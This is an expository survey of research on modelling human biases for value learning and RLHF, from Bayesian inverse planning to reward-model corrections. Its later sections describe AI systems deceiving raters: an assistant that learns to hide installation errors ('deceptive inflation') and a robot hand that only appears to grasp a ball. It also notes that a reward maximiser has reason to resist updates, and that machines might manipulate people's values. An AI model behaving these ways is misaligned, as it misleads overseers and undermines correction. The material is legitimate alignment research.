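In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) added two more kinds of mistake to the short-sighted planner. At each step, the agent may confuse its goal with a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and may later correct itself. It may also carry out an action it didn't intend, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

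Eighteen people watched the gem task and 27 watched the block task, and at intervals they said what they thought the agent was trying to do. The full model's answers correlated with the average human answers at 0.87 in the gem task and 0.86 in the block task. When the blocks spelled "paer", people concluded that the agent wanted "pear". The softmax model favoured "reap", which takes fewer moves to spell from there.

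The softmax model did slightly better than the full model on unintended actions in the gem task. It also did well on short-sighted plans in the block task, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which look much like random slips. In the gem task, the best-fitting rationality parameter for the softmax model was 0.125, the lowest value that Alanqary and colleagues tried, so an even lower one might have fitted better. As in the 2009 maze experiments, the model had no way to represent one kind of behaviour, so fitting it required treating the agent as very erratic.

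When there was a mistake, 81% of participants noticed it in the gem task and 70% in the block task, but in the block task they correctly identified unintended actions only 20% of the time. People can apparently infer a goal despite a mistake, without working out what the mistake was, at least when they have a short list of goals to choose from.

The richer model took more computation, with 100 guesses per goal instead of ten, averaged over ten runs. The softmax model took even more, because it needs a value for every state and eight blocks have about 400,000 possible arrangements. To run it at all, Alanqary and colleagues had to calculate values only for the arrangements the agent passed through.

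### Thinking time as an unknown

Under the softmax rule, the chance of a mistake depends on how much reward the mistake loses, not on how hard the right action is to find. A softmax walker is as likely to reach a café at the end of a winding alley as a café the same distance along a straight street. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) replaces β with an *inference budget*, the number of steps a person's planning runs before they act. The observer infers this budget together with the rewards.

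An extra unknown normally multiplies the computation required. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A program that searches 20 moves ahead first searches one move ahead, then two, and so on. If it keeps those intermediate answers, the observer can score all 20 budgets by running only the 20-move search.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on five simulated agents that looked between 1 and 20 moves ahead in a maze with five exits. It recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly and predicted 44% of their next moves, compared with 20% for a softmax model. The researchers suggest that the remaining errors all came from wrong estimates of how much the agents valued each exit. If so, the method inferred how the agents planned much better than what they wanted, even though its model of planning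 was exactly right.

With real people, the gains were small. Jacob and colleagues tested the budget model on nearly 47,000 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour and another picks it out. When they grouped players by skill, the model identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for a model with a softmax parameter. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, it did slightly worse than the softmax model, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess, the budget model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best rival method and 42.1% for simple imitation.

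The inferred budgets were plausible. They were larger for stronger chess players and for players with more time or tougher opponents. This result is useful for measuring how people plan, but it doesn't show how well the method infers values, because all the players had the same known reward, winning.

### Letting a language model judge

A person watching a stranger has no ready-made list of possible goals like the three gems. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), a language model generates a list of what an agent might want and estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. When the agent acts, Bayes' rule updates the probabilities of the hypotheses.

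Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, also automate the choice of what to include in the model. Their system starts with as few mental variables as possible and looks only at the latest event. It scores the resulting model by

U = −H − αn

where H is its uncertainty about the answer, n is the number of mental variables, and α is a small penalty for each. If the score is too low, the system adds a goal, a belief or an observation, or looks further back in time.

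In one test story, a florist named Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them in a bouquet. The system's first model leaves out her action, so it gives a probability of 0.5 that she thinks the roses are fresh. The uncertainty is 0.693, and with a penalty of 0.04 the score is −0.733, just below the threshold of −0.693. The system therefore adds her action and her goal. These are evidence of her belief, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet and uses these roses probably thinks they are fresh.

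On five sets of questions about what characters believe and want, AutoToM averaged 81%. GPT-4o, the language model inside it, scored 63% when it answered the questions directly. Versions in which the researchers specified the variables by hand scored 83%, so automating that step lowered accuracy only slightly. The comparison models date from early 2025 or before, so the gap may differ for current ones. AutoToM still needs a fair amount of computation because it calls the language model many times. Discarding unlikely hypotheses early reduces the amount. Without that step, the system used 53% more text on average for about the same accuracy.

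This approach avoids the computation that planning requires, because a language model estimates directly how likely an action is, using what it has learned about human behaviour instead of a planner. Evans and colleagues had to state in their program that a person's preferences are their rewards before discounting, so a critic can object to that assumption. A language model's estimate of how likely someone who values their health is to smoke relies on similar assumptions, but nobody has written them down. If the model has had the usual training as an assistant, it may also underestimate human error, since Binz and colleagues found that such training makes models worse at predicting what people do.

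The scoring rule adds another risk because it rewards certainty whether or not the answer is right. Researchers can check the system's answer about Kavya because the story fixes what she believes. But the system could keep adding variables until it was sure that Fred, the smoker, likes smoking, and researchers would have no answer key to correct it.

### Cost or identifiability?

Computing and programming time explain much about how the work on bias models began. Exact inference limited Evans and colleagues to small maps. Writing the code for a model of this general kind could take weeks, according to MIT, so researchers could test few ideas.

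The amount of computation required is a weaker explanation of why the work stayed small. By 2020 inverse plan search could handle a task with 10³⁰ possible situations, and by 2023 there was a way to infer people's thinking time with almost no extra computation. Researchers applied these tools to gems, words and chess moves, where the goal is known or comes from a short list. More computing power would not have helped with the harder cases. The probability of 0.59 that the restaurant walker prefers the café was already calculated exactly. Skalse and Abate's two gym members behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart with a faster computer. Christiano's imaginary researcher had unlimited computing power and still didn't know how to proceed. Evans and Stuhlmüller also moved on for reasons other than the amount of computation required.

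The two obstacles are partly connected. In Dubey and colleagues' experiment, the smallest diagrams took little computation to analyse but revealed little about how players planned. Deeper diagrams generally revealed more, but the computation needed for exact planning grows quickly with the size of the diagram. Faster computation should therefore make it easier to measure biases in tasks with known rewards. The fastest tools appeared only in 2025, so researchers have had little time to try this on a large scale.

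Identifiability still looks like a larger obstacle to learning values than computation, because unlimited computation would not remove it. The modest results on human data probably discouraged investment as well. In chess, where there are millions of recorded moves and the players' goals are not in dispute, a better model of limited thinking improved predictions by less than half a percentage point.

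## Could better bias models rescue ambitious value learning?

In October 2018, three years after he and Stuhlmüller proposed teaching machines about human bias, Owain Evans told Davey that "one of our results in a sense is realizing that this is very difficult". He gave the example of someone who has promised to clean the house, gets a last-minute invitation to a party and goes instead. This person may have given in to temptation or may value living for the moment. A better model of temptation could show how strongly parties attract people who would rather keep their promises, but it wouldn't by itself show whether this person is one of them.

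Rohin Shah reached a firmer conclusion at about the same time. Between late 2018 and February 2019 he published a series of essays, most of them his own, called the Value Learning sequence. His recap in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. A system that learns from people's behaviour can do better than they do only if it accounts for their mistakes.
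2. Nobody can infer both the mistakes and the values from behaviour without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann had proved.
3. Researchers could supply those assumptions by writing down a model of human mistakes, but people are so complicated that any such model would be wrong.
4. A wrong model produces a wrong reward function, which is dangerous if a capable system maximises it.

The claims about hand-written models are judgements rather than theorems. Every model is wrong in some detail, and later evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Chan and colleagues found that an observer who knew only what kind of bias a person had could often infer their rewards fairly well, while Skalse and Abate proved that a tiny error about discounting can ruin the result. Shah allowed that a slightly wrong model might lead to a good outcome. He listed several approaches that researchers were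 still pursuing but declined to rate them, because he thought unfinished ideas were hard to judge from what people had written about them.

Some of these approaches add assumptions about how behaviour relates to values, for example that regret is a sign of a mistake. Shah was optimistic about assuming that what people say and what they do should mostly agree, with rules for the cases where they don't, but he knew of no work on such rules. Fred smokes every day and says he wants to stop, so the values inferred for him would depend on the rule.

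### Learning from people who make mistakes

Stuart Russell was more hopeful that science could supply the model. In *Human Compatible* (2019), a Future of Life Institute interview about his book of the same name, he discusses the Go champion Lee Sedol, who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed Lee was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose, since he made losing moves. In fact, he couldn't calculate the winning ones. Russell therefore thinks machines will need to understand the limits of human cognition, and that psychologists should identify those limits.

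Russell knew Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, but it did not worry him. He accepts that the chess champion Garry Kasparov could logically have wanted to lose every game and been so bad at losing that he kept playing excellent moves. But he argues that it would be meaningless to say that a player wants to win if that player resigns whenever he could win in one move. Russell proposes an assumption of *minimal rationality*, that people usually make the obvious choice when there is one. If someone takes a $1,000 bill instead of a lump of coal, we should conclude that they prefer the money. An observer can start with such easy choices and work towards harder ones.

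This assumption excludes the reversed explanation of Kasparov's play. The observer still has to bring it to the data, as the theorem requires, and Russell thought he and Armstrong differed mainly in emphasis. The assumption also works much better for Lee than for Fred. Lighting a cigarette takes no calculation, so minimal rationality suggests Fred wants to smoke. Russell recognises that people also act from weakness of will and in anger, but an observer then needs another rule to decide which obvious choices to discount.

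Russell considers another limit on human rationality even more important. In principle, a person is always deciding how to move some 600 muscles to get the best result over the rest of time. Nobody can solve that problem, so people make commitments and then choose among the few options these leave open. Russell kept answering the interviewer's questions rather than trade stocks on his phone because he had agreed to the interview. An observer who didn't know about that commitment might infer that he disliked trading stocks. A good model of a person therefore has to include their existing commitments as well as their biases.

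### Would an approximate reward function be enough?

Some researchers accept that the inferred reward function will be wrong and try to make the errors less harmful. Errors are most dangerous when a machine searches many plans for the highest score, because the search tends to find plans that the reward function overrates.

Suppose an assistant can choose among 1,000 plans, and its reward function is right about all but one of them. It ranks that plan first, but the plan is actually a disaster worth −100. An assistant that maximises this reward function will always choose the disaster. A *quantilizer* instead picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of the plans. If it picks from the top 10%, the chance of disaster is 1 in 100. If the other 99 plans are worth 8 on average, the expected result is 0.99 × 8 − 0.01 × 100, or about 6.9. If it picks from the top 1%, the other nine plans may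 be worth 9.5 on average, but the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 10 and the expected result falls to about −1.5.

A bias model that would be too inaccurate for a maximiser might therefore be good enough for a quantilizer. But the quantilizer gives up some of the improvement on human choices that was the reason for inferring values. It also needs a starting list in which disastrous plans are rare. Shah regarded such methods as ways of avoiding catastrophe, a more modest goal than producing good outcomes.

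Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about what people want. He doubts that anyone could build the right objective into a machine, partly because people don't fully know their own preferences. For example, he has never tried durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting, so he doesn't know whether he would like it. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports that he expects a machine to be safe because it is uncertain and must look to people for guidance.

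A machine that is unsure what someone wants can do better by asking. Suppose booking the right restaurant is worth 1, booking the wrong one is worth −1, and an assistant is 70% sure that someone wants donuts. Booking the donut store at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Asking first is worth 1 if the person answers correctly, so the assistant should ask unless the inconvenience of asking outweighs the gain of 0.6.

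Shah's objection concerns a machine that has already learned everything it can and so has nothing to gain by asking. It averages over the reward functions it still considers possible and maximises the average, which is itself a single reward function. *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of Russell's book, raises a similar problem under the name *fully updated deference*. If the assistant wrongly believes that people's answers add nothing to what it learned from their dinners, its estimate will stay at 70% and it will book the donut store without asking. Uncertainty gives people time to correct a machine, but the machine still needs a roughly accurate model of how their corrections relate to what they want. The review describes Russell's plan as accounting for human irrationality "through our scientific knowledge", so his plan needs good bias models too.

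### Is there a true reward function to find?

Shah raises a further objection that applies even if psychologists discover every human bias. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), he imagines that people can copy themselves as software. Many people now believe that everyone should have an equal vote, but under that rule someone who made millions of copies of themselves could decide an election. People would have to reconsider what they value about equality. A reward function inferred from their behaviour today can't include their conclusion, because they haven't reached it yet.

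Shah was therefore fairly confident that nobody should use IRL to infer a reward function and then maximise it over the long term, even if IRL became as good as people are at working out each other's goals. Updating the function as people change wouldn't be enough, because a machine that maximises the current version has a reason to prevent updates and may carry out irreversible plans. He thought IRL could still be useful for learning what people want in their present circumstances, for example that a household robot shouldn't break vases.

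Whether this means that no true reward function exists depends partly on definitions. Shah pointed out that one could describe a person as having a single enormous reward function covering every possible future, and being badly mistaken about most of it. One could also describe people as having values that suit their present surroundings and that change. He thought the second description was closer to what people ordinarily mean by "values".

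Stuart Armstrong also doubted that there was a ready-made reward function to discover, but he wanted to construct one. The Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes his research agenda as a kind of IRL in which people supply the assumptions and the method, and the AI does most of the inferring. Because behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, Armstrong looked for them in people's mental models. A *partial preference* compares two imagined situations that differ in one respect, such as walking down an alley and being mugged versus staying on the main street. Short hypothetical questions could bring out many more. The AI would give each one a weight, extend it to new situations, and add them up. It would also take account of *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about what one's preferences should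 be.

Suppose Fred's desire for a cigarette has a weight of 3 and his desire to stay healthy has a weight of 2, so smoking wins. Fred also wishes that cravings had less power over him. If this meta-preference halves the weight of the craving, health wins by 2 to 1.5, but if it reduces the weight by only a quarter, smoking still wins by 2.25 to 2. The result depends on the size of the reduction, which is one of many choices that such a procedure leaves to its designers. Armstrong recognised that there were many such choices, and hoped that most of them would not matter much as long as every version avoided disasters.

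Armstrong called his starting point a normative assumption, since the facts don't force anyone to count these mental comparisons as a person's preferences. He thought there was a little over a 10% chance that his approach could lead to a safe AI, and a 95% chance that some of its ideas would help other approaches. He later tried the method on an invented agent with contradictory preferences, in *Full toy model for preference learning*, and came to think there might be a cleaner way to combine those preferences.

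People tend to reject values that someone else tells them they have. If a machine announced that it had worked out Fred's true preferences, Fred might well disagree just because it had told him. Armstrong suggested involving people in constructing their values, and even considered letting the machine subtly manipulate them towards the result if everyone was confident that the result was safe. Such manipulation would take away some of the control over their own values that the method is supposed to protect.

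Armstrong nevertheless had a good reply to anyone who hoped to avoid the problem. If AI systems come to determine most of what happens, their decisions will settle questions about human values whether or not anyone has written down the answers. He also argued that several rival approaches, including Christiano's amplification, would need at least a simplified account of a person's preferences.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that any single reward function can represent a person's values. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may be unable to say which option is better, yet not think them equally good. If they still can't say which is better after a small pay rise is added to the second option,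 no utility function can describe their view, because a function that valued the original options equally would now favour the second, and one that valued them unequally would mean the person already had a preference.

A machine that must give each option a number would fill this gap itself, and might then steer the person towards a life they had not chosen. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't reject reward functions for every decision. When people buy groceries or plan a journey, they can usually weigh cost against quality, so a single scale may be adequate. Choosing between a café and a donut store is probably such a case, so the donut eater's lapses are easier to model than decisions about a career or a country.

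*The Specification Trap* makes a similar argument against Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about which reward function a person has. The proposal assumes that the person has one, so more observations would lead such a machine to settle on some reward function even if none were right.

### A smaller job for bias models

Shah began working on biases because he believed that a superintelligent system would have to act as if it were maximising a utility function. People could then choose only the function. By February 2019 he thought he could infer almost nothing about real systems from this argument, because some utility function fits any behaviour. Designers are therefore free to build systems that do not pursue a fixed goal, such as ones that follow human norms or keep using feedback from people. He concluded that a system needs such feedback to produce good long-term outcomes.

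In the 2020 interview with Filan on AXRP, Shah said he no longer agreed with his original motivation and wasn't at all convinced his paper on learning biases would matter for aligning very capable AI. He also mostly agreed with Filan's case for Boltzmann rationality. In his view, a model of human choice mainly has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one. He accepted that such a model would probably lead to the wrong answer about a mistake people make repeatedly.

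Shah used eating cake as an example of a short-term preference that a machine shouldn't take too seriously. Filan replied that people can enjoy cake and still care about living a long time, and that a machine would also see them putting on their seatbelts. Shah answered that a machine assuming perfect planning might conclude that people mind dying in accidents but don't mind dying from the effects of eating cake. An observer can always add another distinction of this kind to make a mistake look deliberate.

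Shah could defend such a simple model because he now expected machines to use it differently. He imagined that an AI system asked to design a city would read about urban planning, survey the future residents and check its plans with the person who had asked. He guessed that inferring people's goals from their behaviour would supply much less than a fifth of what the system needed. An error about human bias does less damage in such a system, because people have other chances to correct it. Shah still thought that researchers would have to account for biases at some point.

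Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend this change of aim on philosophical grounds. They call approaches *preferentist* if they treat preferences as an adequate account of human values and satisfying them as the goal of alignment. In their view, people construct preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn, reflect and adapt to their circumstances. For example, someone may come to want less because they live under oppression, and it would be odd to treat those reduced wants as their real interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose AI system should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects would have to agree on. When a person faces a hard choice between incomparable options, a good assistant would help them understand it and leave the decision to them.

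Such an assistant still has to understand the person it is helping, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to give it a detailed model of human decision-making. They recommend basing the model on *resource rationality* rather than listing biases or learning them freely from data. Like the bounded optimality that Russell had planned to use, resource rationality explains many apparent mistakes as sensible ways to save effort. Habits, for instance, spare people the work of planning. The idea rules out a planner that seeks the worst result, so they suggest that it may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

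Resource rationality doesn't explain Fred's smoking very well, since he has had years to think about it. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would give more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, which favours his wish to quit over the cigarette he lights without thinking. That is a normative assumption, though one many people would accept. A good assistant would also have to decide what to do when Fred asks it to buy cigarettes. It would again face the question of whether his smoking reflects a bias or a value, but it can discuss this with Fred, and a wrong answer affects one purchase rather than every decision a machine makes on his behalf.

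Later papers mostly extend the case against satisfying preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their dealings with AI systems. If so, measuring success by satisfied preferences would not distinguish a system that respects people's choices from one that changes what they want to something easy to provide. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues object that AI researchers have relied for decades on idealised rational agents instead of a deep understanding of human values. Better bias models would answer only part of this objection, because they still describe people by how they depart from an idealised rational agent.

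Research on bias models has continued with narrower aims. Banerjee and colleagues, who inferred what drivers overlook, point out that AI agents trained by playing with other AI agents, without regard to human biases, cooperate poorly with people. A bias model can help agents cooperate with people even if nobody works out those people's values.

*Position* (2026) argues that AI should follow people's aspirations rather than their flaws. It proposes a minimum set of standards that no system may violate, allows many different values beyond that minimum, and accepts that this would rule out a vast range of preferences that people actually have. Developers would not need to infer from behaviour whether a cruel preference was a mistake, because they would exclude it for violating the standards even if the person sincerely held it.

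## Bias models in the training of language models

Developers of language models mostly learn what people want by asking them. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers train a *reward model*, a network that scores each answer, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the method used to train InstructGPT. Asking people for judgments has an advantage over observing their actions, because Fred can prefer advice on quitting to advice on cheap cigarettes even while he smokes. But raters have biases too, and the standard formula treats a rater's bias much as IRL treats the donut eater's lapses.

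### A choice between two answers

With only two options, A and B, the softmax rule becomes

P(A chosen) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr(A)) gives

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Developers usually set β to 1 and adjust the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They therefore assume Boltzmann rationality, so anything a rater does consistently looks like a preference.

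Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 65% of the time. Solving the formula for the difference in reward, with β = 1, gives

r(long) − r(short) = ln(0.65/0.35) ≈ 0.62

The reward model learns to add 0.62 to a long answer's score for length alone, so a short answer that is better by 0.4 still scores 0.22 lower. Collecting more comparisons only makes this estimate more precise.

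The next stage of training can greatly exaggerate this preference. Developers normally penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) gives the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, which multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward and τ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales. If the original model gave long and short answers equally often and τ is 0.1, the raters' preference for long answers, which was less than 2 to 1, becomes odds of about 490 to 1 under this policy.

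A developer who knew about the 0.62 could subtract it from the score of every long answer. But someone would first have to decide that the long and short answers were equally good, because a rater who likes long answers for explaining more isn't making a mistake.

### Some answers are more reliable than others

A single β for all comparisons only sets the scale of the rewards. The value of β matters more when some feedback is more reliable than the rest, or when the observer already knows roughly how large the rewards are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, therefore estimated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and decisions about when to stop a robot. They gave a simulated person four known reward functions to pursue, asked for five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that best explained the responses.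 They then used that β to infer an unknown reward.

In small grid worlds, this worked better than assuming β = 1 when the person made many errors. Setting β too high did more harm than setting it too low. If someone mistakenly picks an option that is worse by 2, that choice has a probability of 12% under the true reward function with β = 1, but less than one in 20,000 with β = 5, so a single mistake can practically rule out the true reward function when β is too high.

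Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases, including short-sightedness and a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment. It didn't help with optimism, and an observer who knew the exact bias often did much better than one who only fitted β. With a lower β, the observer trusts the person less but still doesn't know in which direction the person errs.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls and answered easier comparison questions. Fitting β improved what the observer learned from the demonstrations but made little difference for the comparisons, because people answered them almost perfectly. It helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) later applied Jeon and colleagues' formula to six kinds of feedback, including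 ratings and corrections.

### Discounting suspect choices

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (May 2026), Horter, Markham and colleagues went further and gave each comparison its own β. One of their examples is a well-known puzzle about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

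A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a bias. The comparison then gets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The judge looks at the answer the rater chose, so a rater who gets the Linda puzzle right keeps nearly full weight.

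This can overturn a biased majority. If three raters choose the biased answer for every one who chooses the correct answer, the reward model will still favour the correct answer as long as the correct choices have more than three times the β of the biased ones. But β never falls below zero, so the method can discount a choice but not reverse it. If every rater made the same mistake, the method could not recover the correct answer.

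Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions written to provoke biases, one of 205 and the other of about 29,000. They simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred in a chosen proportion of cases. The table shows how often a small language model, Mistral 7B, answered correctly after training on the larger set. Before training, it was right 42.4% of the time.

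| Biased choices for each correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In the middle row, training exaggerated the simulated raters' bias. The raters were right a quarter of the time, but the model trained on their choices with a fixed β was right less than 2% of the time. On the smaller set, the method also did far better than a fixed β, but with only 21 test questions, its advantage over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

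The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each kind of bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but hardly changed for the four kinds where it was close to chance. Horter and colleagues had also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was consistently wrong, and reversed its answers there.

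Every question in these tests had an answer that the researchers counted as correct or least biased. On the smaller set, the judge picked the biased answer 98% of the time, so a model trained directly on the judge's choices would be a harder comparison. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend doing so for biases that psychologists have documented over many years, but no such research shows whether a rater is wrong to prefer blunt advice.

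### Prospect theory as a training objective

KTO, short for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, draws on *prospect theory*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In this account, people compare outcomes with a reference point, and losses affect them more than equal gains. In the 1992 version, the typical person values a gain of z at z^0.88 and a loss of z at −2.25 × z^0.88, so a gain of $100 counts as about 58 and a loss of $100 as about −129.

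Ethayarajh and colleagues built a training objective on this idea. A common alternative to RLHF, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. KTO needs only single answers marked good or bad, which are easier to collect. It gives each answer the value

v = σ(β(r − z₀)) if the answer is good, or σ(β(z₀ − r)) if it is bad

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and r measures how much more likely training has made the answer. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has moved overall from its original behaviour. Training raises the average value. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the S-shaped curve σ because Kahneman and Tversky's formula made training unstable.

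KTO matched or beat DPO in models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, replacing DPO with KTO raised a model's score on school mathematics problems from 40.0% to 53.5%.

Loss aversion, the best-known finding of prospect theory, contributed little to this success. By default, KTO weights good and bad answers equally, so it has no loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues gave bad answers twice the weight of good ones, close to the human ratio of 2.25, the mathematics score fell to 47.0% and the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. The reference point and the curve did help. One explanation the researchers offer is that the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so training largely ignores answers that are very hard for the model to learn, which may be mislabelled. This protects against random labelling errors more than against biases.

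Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman model a bias to find the preference behind it, whereas KTO is designed to maximise value as people perceive it, biases included. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when raters contradict each other, each default KTO update favours the majority's answer, but DPO can end up favouring the minority's if the original model strongly preferred it. If 65% of raters like long answers for no good reason, following the majority does not correct that bias.

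Other researchers adopted the objective for new tasks. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) applied it to image generators, and *MR-Align* (2025) used it to make reasoning models more factually accurate. *MR-Align* mentions that the objective can handle unequal numbers of good and bad examples, a practical advantage that doesn't depend on the psychology being right.

### Raters who see only part of the work

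A rater can also go wrong by reasoning sensibly from too little information. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. As in the closed café example, the mistake came from a false belief, but here it was the rater's belief about what the machine did.

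In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. They assume that the rater follows the softmax rule but scores each log by the average value of what might have produced it. Suppose a failed installation is worth −5, a failure with hidden error messages −6, and not attempting the installation 0. If the log is empty and the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, the rater values the log at 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6. That is better than the −5 for a log that shows the error, so training favours hiding the error.

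Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The policy looks better because it makes the rater overestimate its work more than the best policy would. The opposite problem is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underrated, for example by filling the log with details that the user doesn't want. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, which leaves no time to plan next week's. They prove that if the log depends only on what happened, a policy that looks best but isn't must have at least one of these faults when compared with a best policy that doesn't look best.

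The obvious remedy is to model what the rater believes. Lang and colleagues tested this in four cases with simulated raters whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that took the beliefs into account found it in three cases, although they attribute one of those to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so ratings can't be used to determine how the two differ in value.

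Nobody could list a rater's beliefs about everything an assistant might have done, so Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling only the features the rater cares about and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. They show why this matters with an example of a rater who reviews code and misses a security flaw.

Suppose a rater gives 2 to a safe, working program, 2 to a working program whose flaw they miss, and −3 to one whose flaw they notice. A system that models the rater as noticing every flaw must fit a single penalty to two flawed programs with different scores, and the best fit is 2.5. A system with information about what the rater missed excludes the second program when estimating the penalty, and correctly infers 5. It can then apply that penalty to the second program as well. But if the rater had never noticed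 a flaw in any program, their ratings would contain no information about the penalty for flaws, and a reward function that favoured flaws would fit equally well.

Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model to represent the rater's beliefs, perhaps by prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator. They haven't tested this, and they point out that a model can imitate what people say without internally representing what they believe.

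### What language models expect of people

A language model that stands in for a rater needs to predict realistically how people behave. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well five models from 2024 or earlier predicted which of two gambles people would choose in nearly 10,000 problems. People's actual choices correlated at 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with that rule but at only 0.61 with people's actual choices. Its predictions of what monkeys would choose were closer to people's actual choices than its predictions for people were.

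The models' predictions were noisier when they answered without reasoning first. GPT-4 Turbo's answers fitted a mixture in which it sometimes ignored the probabilities.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to infer preferences from choices. The models saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's. The models and the people both reasoned as if the chooser were rational, as the observers did in Baker's experiments. A developer who checks a model's inferences about preferences against human judgement could therefore find excellent agreement and miss the error that the model and people share.

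Binz and colleagues (2026) found that assistant training makes models worse at predicting people. This is the closest evidence from 2026, and it suggests that the problem remains, although they didn't repeat Liu and colleagues' test. Other studies measure how models themselves choose, not how well they predict people. For example, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models answer more like people in tasks about preferences, but often give the rational answer in tasks about beliefs.

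Language models' own choices are a poor substitute for predictions of people's choices, because findings about how models choose vary so much. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that GPT-4o treated probabilities accurately, while *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that all the models it tested distorted probabilities more than people did.

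The likely danger in Lang and Forré's proposal is that the model will assume the rater noticed the flaw in the code. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model directly whether a choice reflects a bias. A model may recognise a famous bias when asked about it but still fail to predict that people will show it.

### Correct the ratings or improve them?

These studies give some support to modelling bias explicitly. Horter and colleagues show that discounting suspect choices can prevent a large error, and Lang and colleagues show that modelling the rater's beliefs can remove an incentive to deceive. However, both studies used simulated raters, and the researchers decided in advance what counted as a mistake. Ghosal and colleagues did test people, but only seven, and on rewards that the experimenters had assigned.

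The alternative is to collect better judgements, which need less correction. Ghosal and colleagues' user study supports this too, since a fitted β had little to improve when the comparisons were easy. For the robot hand, adding a second camera would probably be simpler and more reliable than modelling what raters believe when they see the first camera's video.

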